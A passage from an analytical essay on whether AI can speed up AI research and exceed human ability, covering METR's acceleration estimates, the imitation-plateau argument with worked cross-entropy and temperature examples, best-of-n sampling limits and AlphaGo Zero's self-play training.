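The table allows a rough comparison with METR's results. At Naam's estimate, the loop would make software progress at most 1.25 times as fast as without AI's help. METR's central figures imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a $G$ of about 0.4. The bottom of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration with 80% of it due to AI, gives a speedup of about 1.24 and would fit Naam's upper value. This comparison assumes that AI contributed nothing to the pace before October 2025 and that the loop has already had its full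 effect. Both assumptions make $G$ look smaller than it is. So does including progress from additional chips, because software must then have sped up by a factor of more than 1.7 to raise overall progress that much. Naam's estimate therefore looks too low for Anthropic in late 2026, unless METR has overestimated AI's contribution.

His argument about cost is stronger. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If a company has to multiply its spending to keep up a doubled pace, progress will slow when spending stops growing, however much AI has helped.

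### What researchers expect from here

Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He calls this "lossy self-improvement", because some of each gain is lost to friction before it reaches the next model. Today's tools are good at improving one measurable quantity, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together in a single system. He remembers the excitement during his PhD, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically searching for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

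Lambert also doubts that one person can direct hundreds of agents. A researcher gains a lot from using three or four, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of three or four hundred useful tasks every day. He expects AI systems to have the same problem when they direct agents. He also thinks companies are very unlikely to let AI systems run experiments on billions of dollars' worth of computing without people deciding what to bet on.

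Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, so METR's doubling doesn't contradict him. One year of faster progress fits both a growing feedback loop and a single large gain from automating the easier parts of the work. The next few years should show which is happening, because if Lambert is right, the pace should stop rising once AI has taken over coding and routine experiments. His objection about management is more convincing for today's assistants than for expert-level AI, which would choose tasks as well as a good human researcher.

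Ord thinks current systems may manage hill-climbing, which means making many small changes and keeping the ones that help. But he thinks they have not yet shown that they can produce an idea as new as connectionism, which proposed building intelligence from networks of simple units. He defines transformative AI as able at least to double the pace of science and to take over the world. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century away.

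AI researchers were divided even before most of these measurements existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers know more about what the newest systems can do, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

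Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion probably overstates concern across the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through papers or workshops on self-improving AI, and most did not take part. Seventeen participants also expected companies to increasingly keep the systems most capable of AI research for internal use. A year later, METR needed scores from unreleased models to see how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

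## Why learning from human data might stop at human level

AI already seems to speed up progress at Anthropic, though it is still below expert level. If later models reach expert level, the limits of imitating humans could keep them there for some time, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls an "imitation plateau". These limits would apply only to the extent that the models' abilities come from human text rather than reinforcement learning.

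### What the training loss rewards

Take a single point in a text, such as the start of an answer to a question. Let $q(x)$ be the share of human texts that continue with token $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives to $x$. The average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is

$$L(p) = -\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) = -\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The model can't change the first sum on the right, which measures how unpredictable the text is in itself. The last sum is never negative. This follows from the fact that $\ln z \le z-1$ for any positive $z$, with equality only when $z=1$:

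$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}-1\right) = \sum_x p(x) - \sum_x q(x) = 0$$

The loss is therefore smallest when $p(x) = q(x)$ for every token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that matches people at every step also produces any given essay, proof or program as often as people do. This assumes plain sampling, in which the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

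Suppose 70% of people who write down the capital of Australia put Canberra and 30% put Sydney. If the model gives Canberra a probability of $p$, its average penalty is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$.

| Probability given to Canberra | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.99 would be more accurate about Australia's capital, but its penalty would be more than twice as high, and training would push it back towards 0.7. At 0.7, a model using plain sampling is right 70% of the time, the same as the people who wrote its training text. Always choosing the most likely answer would do better here, and the next section discusses such methods. The result describes a perfect learner with unlimited text. Real models fall short of that, but imitation training pushes them towards it.

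### From the typical author to the best one

Taken at face value, the example puts the ceiling at the typical author. But the 70% is an average over different people. Suppose half of the authors are geographers, who are right 95% of the time, and the other half are right 45% of the time. Suppose also that the passage so far is in a style that 90% of the geographers use and only 10% of the others. The model can then infer a 90% chance that a geographer is writing, and it will be right

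$$0.9\times0.95 + 0.1\times0.45 = 90\%$$

of the time. So the right prompt can raise a model well above its average author, and fine-tuning on experts' answers has a similar effect that doesn't depend on the prompt. The ceiling at the typical author is easy to get past.

A ceiling at the best author is harder to escape, because no prompt can pick out an author better than the best one. A model under this ceiling can still know more than any single person, because it can imitate the best geographer, chemist and tax lawyer. It can also write in one pass the kind of encyclopedia article that a dozen people would spend months revising. But people could have written all of that text, given enough time.

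If this ceiling exists, we can't extend the trend from earlier language models to predict that later ones will surpass humans. Each generation came closer to human performance, but approaching that level is little evidence that models can exceed it. The ceiling wouldn't apply to abilities that training exercises directly, such as predicting the next word or picking up a pattern from a few examples, because nothing in the text limits those to human level.

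### Extrapolating past the best author

A model might learn how an excellent researcher's work differs from an average one's and extrapolate to even better work, but it would soon run short of examples. On an IQ scale, which is a crude measure of research ability, about one person in 32,000 scores above 160. If the bell curve held that far out, only one in 77 billion would score above 200, and there are about eight billion people alive.

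Some of the differences are easy to extrapolate, since a cleverer writer would presumably work faster, make fewer mistakes and know more. It is much harder to work out how such a writer would solve problems that no human author has solved, because the text contains no examples. It is harder still to predict how those new abilities would combine, or what such writers would learn from teachers and colleagues as able as themselves.

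A crime novelist has the same difficulty when she invents a detective cleverer than she is. She can make him seem quick by taking a month to work out a deduction that he makes in seconds, but she can't give him a deduction that she would never have found.

None of this sets a precise limit. A model might extrapolate a little beyond the best human authors but fail to go much further. Even a small lead over the best researchers could matter a great deal if millions of copies of the model had it.

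### The abstraction barrier

A model trained on human data might also be limited to the concepts people already have. Human text describes the world using concepts such as force, gene and inflation, and a model might recombine these without forming a new one. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because something has to experience the physical world and translate it into symbols. Many philosophers would dispute that premise. A weaker worry, which doesn't depend on it, is that text contains people's conclusions about the world but few of the raw observations behind them.

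In their thought experiment, a modern model learns from as many tokens as today's models do, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, today's rapid gains on benchmarks may mostly show that models are mastering knowledge people have already defined and can check.

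The comparison is harsh, because nobody alive before Newton could have reached general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and experiments to get from Newton's laws to Einstein's. A fairer test would be whether a model can make a single advance, starting from what people knew when they made it.

*LLMs can't jump*, a position paper by Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, examines how Einstein arrived at general relativity. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that there were too few observations to infer general relativity from the data, and that nobody can deduce axioms because deduction starts from them. He concludes that the jump takes abduction,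 the invention of a new explanation, and that language models are structurally incapable of it. His case study shows how much a model would have to do, but an account of how Einstein found one theory can't prove that a neural network could never do the same.

Even a model that could form new concepts would have to test them. Genewein and colleagues point out that the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes limits how fast some tests can run, which could hold AI progress to the speed of empirical science. AI research would be slowed less than most fields because its experiments run on computers. Its delays would mainly come from the experiment and training times that already limit the feedback loop.

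### Models that know nothing after 1900 or 1930

Researchers have begun to try versions of the thought experiment. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test* (2026), Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues propose using the rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test of AI. Researchers have to train a new model on old text because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

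Michael Hla, an independent researcher, did this with text from before 1900 and called the model Machina Mirabilis. 张 (2026) describes his results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

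The near miss is hard to interpret. According to the model card for one of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, and this version starts from a stricter base model. A model that answers many leading questions will also sometimes produce an apt phrase by luck.

A larger model called talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, its developers Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested a series of such models on Python, a programming language created decades after 1930. Each model saw a few example programs and had a hundred attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that moved every letter five places along the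 alphabet, and talkie changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses it. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size, so the results show no ceiling yet.

Models with the same design and the same amount of training compute, but trained on modern web text, did far better at Python. Talkie's modern counterpart also did better on more general tests, partly for reasons unrelated to concepts. About half of the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Scanning errors also lowered performance. In controlled experiments, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute.

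Levine and colleagues also used the same kind of penalty as in training to measure how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also found that surprise rose around the cut-off date, in tests on 2,344 events. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. A well-read person in 1930 might have written something similar, as we would expect if the imitation argument is right.

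Some later information still gets into the training data through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, and 张 reports that it can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If such a model seemed to rediscover a theory, its developers would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training data. They could ask the model about later events and count the correct answers, but a low score is weak evidence that nothing leaked if the model is also bad at recalling events from before the cut-off.

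For now, these failures are weak evidence of a barrier. Levine and colleagues planned for their next model to match GPT-3, which came out in 2020, so talkie is far behind the frontier. A modern model of the same size probably couldn't work out an unfamiliar theory from a few hints either.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, tested concept discovery without using old text. He and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravitation in what it had learned. The model had learned something, but it produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. Human concepts can't explain this failure, because the data were simulated orbits. The result suggests that a model can pick up patterns in any kind of data without finding the simple law behind them.

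One result counts against a strict version of the abstraction barrier for AI in general. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. The result is weaker evidence about imitation, since today's leading systems also learn from their own attempts.

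### Running out of human text

Even getting close to these ceilings takes an enormous amount of text. Developers use computing power most efficiently when they increase model size and training text together, but models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images, audio and especially video would extend the supply, but people may not produce those fast enough either. The shortage is probably worst for rare expertise. For example, the web has very little about how to carry out a frontier training run, though it has plenty of beginners' code.

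Models can write as much text as anyone wants, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Suppose a phrase appears in one human sentence in a thousand. If a model uses the phrase at the same rate and writes a thousand sentences, there is a 37% chance that none contains it. A new model trained only on sentences without the phrase may never use it, and then no later model trained the same way will get it back. Rare knowledge disappears first and the text becomes more and more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. Genewein and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) as evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own raw output leads to a plateau or even decline.

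Later work found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it, or by filtering what the models write. A simple case shows why keeping the human text helps. Suppose a model has to learn one number, such as the average length of a sentence, from a batch of text, and its estimate has an error with variance $v$. The model then writes a new batch, and the next model learns from that. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a fresh error, and after $t$ rounds the variance is $tv$. If each new batch joins all the earlier ones, it makes up only $1/t$ of the text in round $t$, so its error counts for only $1/t$ as much. The total variance is

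$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}v \approx 1.64v$$

After ten rounds, the variance is $10v$ if new text replaces the old, and about $1.55v$ if the old text is kept. Keeping the human text stops the model from getting much worse, but doesn't make it better than the human text. The model can only become better if the filter adds information the model lacked.

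A more ambitious plan is to have a model write a new body of text as someone slightly better than the best human author, then train the next model on it. Suppose this takes a model with $k$ times as many weights. It needs roughly $k$ times as much text, and each token takes $k$ times as much computation to write, so producing the text takes roughly $k^2$ times as much computation as before. With $k=2$, successive rounds take 4, 16 and 64 times the original amount. If available computing power only doubled each time, every round would take twice as long as the one before, and improvement would slow down.

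This calculation assumes that the number of weights has to grow in step with ability, which is a guess. It also assumes that models don't become cheaper to run. If better algorithms cut running costs threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, they would offset each fourfold rise in about 15 months, and the rounds would stop getting longer. The loop would also have to include running experiments as well as writing papers, because a paper has little value if the experiment it reports never took place.

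### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the main objection to the imitation ceiling in his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, the keeper of a weather station looks at the thermometer and writes down 14.2°C. A model predicting this entry can't see the thermometer, so to do well it has to forecast the weather.

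The loss falls as forecasts improve, whether or not people can forecast that well. Suppose the model predicts temperature from only the time of year, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If it learns to forecast with a standard deviation of 1 degree, its average loss per entry falls by $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 degrees lowers the loss by another $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, even if no human forecaster has ever been that accurate.

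A lot of writing is like the station's log. News stories report events that nobody foresaw, and machine-learning papers report results that researchers learned only by running experiments. A model that could predict such papers perfectly would contain a great deal of information about which ideas work. This is consistent with the cross-entropy result, because human text records facts about the world as well as human judgement, and a model that matched it perfectly would have to predict both.

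Real models may not get that far. For example, someone might use a computer to find the remainder when a 300-digit number is divided by a 200-digit one, then put the answer on a web page. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, so it would have to guess the remainder unless it could write out the steps first.

A model may also have the ability without showing it. In an ordinary conversation about tomorrow's weather, the most likely next sentence is what a person would guess, even if the model could make a better forecast. If someone asks a base model to continue a scientific paper dated 2060 that announces a cure for ageing, the best prediction is a good story, whatever the model has learned about biology, because most texts that begin like that are fiction.

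The right prompt, such as the start of a station's log or of a table of results, might bring the knowledge out, and so might further training. The tests of research taste described earlier hint that further training can do this, since small fine-tuned models learned to make the kind of prediction that off-the-shelf models had failed at. Pretraining may have given the small models knowledge that ordinary questions didn't bring out, but the fine-tuning examples could also have taught them the skill from scratch.

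## How a model can outperform the people it learned from without exploring

A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has learned its authors' mistakes along with their knowledge. But whoever runs the model doesn't have to use those probabilities as they stand. Software for running language models usually has a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

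$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model is right 70% of the time, like the people it learned from. At 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%, even though the model has learned nothing new about Australia.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

A perfectly trained model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of the people it learned from who would give that answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is therefore like asking one of those people at random, and sampling at a very low temperature is like asking all of them and taking the most popular answer.

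Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times0.7^2\times0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%$$

With 11 judges the majority is right 92% of the time, and with 25 judges 98%.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share, just as other copies of a model can't catch a flaw that one copy can never detect. If all the judges have the same misconception on 20% of questions, their vote can't be right on more than 80%, however many judges there are. Where most people are wrong, a low temperature makes the model wrong more often than they are. If 60% of authors thought Australia's capital was Sydney, the model would output "Sydney" nearly every time.

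The link between temperature and voting comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. They also prove that the model needs a low temperature to outscore the best expert in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to answer any question. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

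Researchers tested the idea on chess, where ratings give a good measure of skill. They trained small models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models saw each game as a string of text, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

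Most of the gain came from a few positions. Weak players may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many of the blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player by more than random mistakes. Presumably the 2000 player understands things the others don't, which voting can't supply. In support, they found that players' choices varied less in the games with the 1500 cap than in those with lower caps. They could measure this only in positions that came up often, and they had only three groups to compare, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

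A rating of 1500 is also far from expert play. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

For AI research, voting should work well on tasks such as debugging, where most competent people would find the fault and the rest would make various mistakes. It works badly for original ideas, which start out as minority opinions. If one researcher in a hundred would propose the right change to a model's design, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 produces that proposal once in a hundred attempts, and almost never at a low temperature.

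### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides this removal of errors that a model can outperform every individual teacher. It can answer each question as the people who know the subject would, like the model in the last section that could imitate the best geographer, chemist and tax lawyer. It can also combine facts from different people into an answer that none of them could have given.

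To test all three, they invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another test, the experts had their own specialities and each knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model still got almost everything right, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Outside the experiment, too, if people with wrong ideas about medicine write about it as often as doctors do, and in the same style, the text gives a model no basis for favouring the doctors.

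Combining facts was harder. Suppose one expert knows that Maren works for Tolvic, and another knows that Tolvic's office is in the town of Estrel. Neither knows which town Maren works in, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to work it out. Abreu and colleagues propose that a network learns to do this because one general procedure for linking two facts is easier to learn than every linked answer separately. Once it has the procedure, it can also link two facts when no single expert knew both.

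The model learned nearly all the individual facts. On questions that needed facts from two experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a crude guess based on which names often occur together. When it wrote down the linking fact before answering, it got more than 60% right. Writing a linking fact such as "Maren works for Tolvic" splits a question that no single expert could answer into two questions, each of which some expert could answer.

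The model in this test was small, with a billion weights, and larger ones may well do better. But the test was easy in one respect, because the model could tell from each question which facts to look for. A researcher often has to notice that two results are related without being asked. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, and a model can learn to predict every paper without comparing any two.

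Two newer tests come closer to real research. *GIANTS* (2026) gives a model a few earlier papers and asks for the main insight of a later paper that built on them. Someone has already chosen the right papers, though, and *GIANTS* treats that choice as a separate part of making a discovery. According to its review of earlier work, models still struggle to produce valuable insights reliably, often because their ideas lack variety or aren't feasible.

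In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result in test data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made discoveries, and they made more when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

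If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many other facts are missing. The more facts appear only once, the more often a model whose probabilities match the data will produce statements it has never seen, and some of those will be true.

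Many of a model's new statements will be false. If each plausible new statement has a one in four chance of being true, given the training data, a model that guesses among them will make three false statements for every discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that no learning method can improve this ratio while the uncertainty stays the same. They also show that, for a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the rate of discovery is at most the share of facts that appear once in the training data multiplied by the highest probability that any new statement is true. If those figures are 20% and 50%, at most 10% of the model's output can be discoveries.

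These models were also answering the kinds of questions their developers had trained them on. So the results from Abreu and colleagues, *GIANTS*, and Uzunoglu and colleagues don't show how often a model would make a useful connection that nobody had asked for. They do suggest that models can produce new truths mixed with a larger number of errors. A way of checking the answers would make those truths usable.

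### Thinking longer and choosing the best attempt

A model can spend more time on a problem than any of the people it learned from did. By writing out its reasoning, it can work through far more steps than it can while computing a single token. But longer reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, all 100 steps in a chain will be right only 37% of the time. If the model catches and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, this rises to 90%. So how much it gains from thinking longer depends heavily on how well it can check its own work.

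Best-of-n sampling uses checking more directly. The model makes $n$ separate attempts and a checker, such as a set of tests for a program, picks the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the checker never makes mistakes, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 100 attempts | With 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | practically certain |
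| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in a trillion | practically none | 0.000001% |

If a model matches a top programmer once in a thousand attempts, someone who paid for 10,000 attempts and had reliable tests to pick out the successes could get a result that good almost every time.

With an imperfect checker, more attempts can make the result worse. Suppose one attempt in 20 is correct and scores 9 out of 10, while one in 10,000 is wrong but scores 10. With 100 attempts, the top-scoring answer is correct 98% of the time. With 10,000, at least one wrong answer will probably score 10, so the top-scoring answer is correct only 37% of the time.

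Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found this pattern on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with the number of attempts and then fell. They designed a method that avoids the decline by limiting how strongly it favours answers the model rarely gives. But they also prove that no method can fully make up for a poor checker. In the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of a good one by at least

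$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the checker's typical error on the model's answers, and $C$ measures how rare good answers are. If there is a single good answer, $C$ is one divided by its probability. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. The checker's typical error is low because it is right about common answers, but it can be badly wrong about the rare good ones.

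### When the model is its own checker

Many tasks have no automatic test, so the model has to judge its own attempts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps using the generation-verification gap, which is the model's accuracy after it keeps only the answers it approves, minus its accuracy before. For example, a model might get 40% of its answers right, and approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it approves, 0.32/(0.32 + 0.24), or 57%, are right, so the gap is 17 percentage points.

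Song and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. With the more stable ways of checking, larger models closed more of the distance to a perfect score. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained much, and one of them went from 9% to 26%. On trivia questions, models of every size gained less than one percentage point.

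Today's models reason much better, so the results on sudoku and mathematics are out of date. The trivia result probably still holds, because a model that doesn't know a date has little basis for recognising the right one. AI research contains both kinds of problem. Checking a derivation or finding a bug is like checking a sudoku, because the model can work out the answer. Judging whether an untried training method will work at large scale may be more like trivia, because the answer depends on facts nobody has observed.

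Making and checking many attempts takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to train the model on the selected attempts until it gives similar answers straight away. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this "sharpening" when the model itself is the judge. Sharpening adds no new information and only brings out knowledge that the model already had but seldom used.

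The simplest judge in their study is the probability the model gives to a complete answer. The most probable answer can differ from the one the model writes when it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose the model begins a solution one way 60% of the time and then splits evenly between three endings, while the other beginning always leads to the same ending. Picking the most likely beginning leads to a solution with a probability of 20%, but the other beginning leads to one with a probability of 40%. Across six tasks and seven models, sampling 50 complete answers and keeping the most probable one often gave better results than picking token by token.

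Sharpening soon runs out. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of retraining, whatever the size of the model. Huang and colleagues also prove a limit in terms of coverage, which is how likely the model already is to produce the answer the judge would rate highest. They measure it by

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \text{the average over questions of } \frac{1}{\text{probability of the top-rated answer}}$$

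In hard cases, a method of this kind needs a number of samples proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. It can easily find and reinforce an answer that the model gives once in 50 attempts, but it has almost no chance of finding one that the model gives once in a quadrillion.

The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of a task. If a proof has 50 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it would need about $2^{50}$ attempts, or roughly a quadrillion, to get a complete proof. But if a checker could confirm each step before the model went on, the model would need about two tries per step, or 100 in all. Selection can therefore produce something that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt, as long as the model can find each step and someone can recognise progress along the way. Recognising progress can be difficult even in mathematics, because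 a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps to complete the proof.

### Whether this is enough for an expert AI researcher

None of these experiments compares a model with expert AI researchers. They cover amateur chess, invented facts, school mathematics and narrow scientific predictions, so any answer about AI research is partly a guess.

For work that can be tested quickly and reliably, such as making code run faster, these methods could probably take a model past the best people. The model would need only a small chance of producing an excellent solution, and some of its attempts would combine known tricks in ways nobody had tried. Such a combination may beat every human-written version of a program without using any new trick.

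Reaching expert level requires less than this. Much of a good researcher's work consists of applying known methods, knowing the literature and avoiding mistakes. Voting, breadth and checking improve all of these, and could probably bring a model trained on human data to expert level if it already sometimes produced expert work and could recognise it. The model might then go somewhat further, because experts don't always work at their best.

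The methods give much less reason to expect ideas far beyond those of the best researchers. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which means acquiring a skill that none of the teachers had. If a model would propose the next transformer once in a quadrillion attempts, neither voting nor selection will find it, and testing even a few thousand candidates could take more chips than any company has. The model would first have to become more likely to propose such ideas, and a model that learns only from judging its own attempts soon stops improving.

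## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that human data lacks

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to produce ideas it would otherwise almost never propose, because the scores come from outside the model. The clearest example is Go, where DeepMind could compare learning from people with learning from the game itself.

### Two ways to learn Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict human players' moves in games on an online Go server. The other belonged to AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and learned only from games against itself.

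The network trained on human games predicted professionals' next moves correctly 54% of the time, compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained program within 24 hours of starting to learn, with both programs searching ahead as they played. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

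The program that imitated humans better therefore played worse, as we would expect if imitation has a ceiling. It was at a disadvantage because the human games came from amateurs, but training on professional games would probably not have made it as strong as AlphaGo Zero. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

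AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations they hadn't known. It evidently learned Go differently from humans, since it was slow to understand ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

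### Search, then distillation

AlphaGo Zero improved by repeatedly training its network to copy a stronger player, which was the same network with time to look ahead. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations from that position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, and the network estimates the winner from there. At each step the search picks the move with the highest value of

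$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, $P$ is the network's initial probability for it, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. The search tries moves with a high $P$ early, but a move's $U$ shrinks each time it is tried, so the search then tries moves with a lower $P$ and returns to whichever moves do well.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The second turns out to lead to better positions, so the search tries the moves 320, 1,200 and 80 times. These counts become new probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%, and training pulls the network towards them. This step is called distillation, which means training a network to produce directly what a slower process or a stronger model produces. Apart from a small term that prevents overfitting, the penalty is

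$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here $z$ is the actual winner of the game, $v$ is the network's estimate of the winner, and $\pi_a$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move $a$. The second term is the cross-entropy loss from imitation training, with the search's choices in place of human ones.

Language models that judged their own answers stopped improving after two or three rounds. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks because the rules of Go determine who won each game, and those results corrected the network when its judgement was wrong. Even after 40 days of training and 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so the network could still learn from the much better moves that search found.

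Go has advantages for training that most fields lack. The program had the exact rules, so it could work out the consequences of any move without making it. A doctor can't try 1,600 continuations of a treatment on the same patient, going back to the start each time. A Go position also has at most 362 possible moves, every game ended within 722 moves, and scoring a game took almost no computation. Silver and colleagues made the program explore by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it might try any move. This was safe because a bad move in a practice game does no harm.

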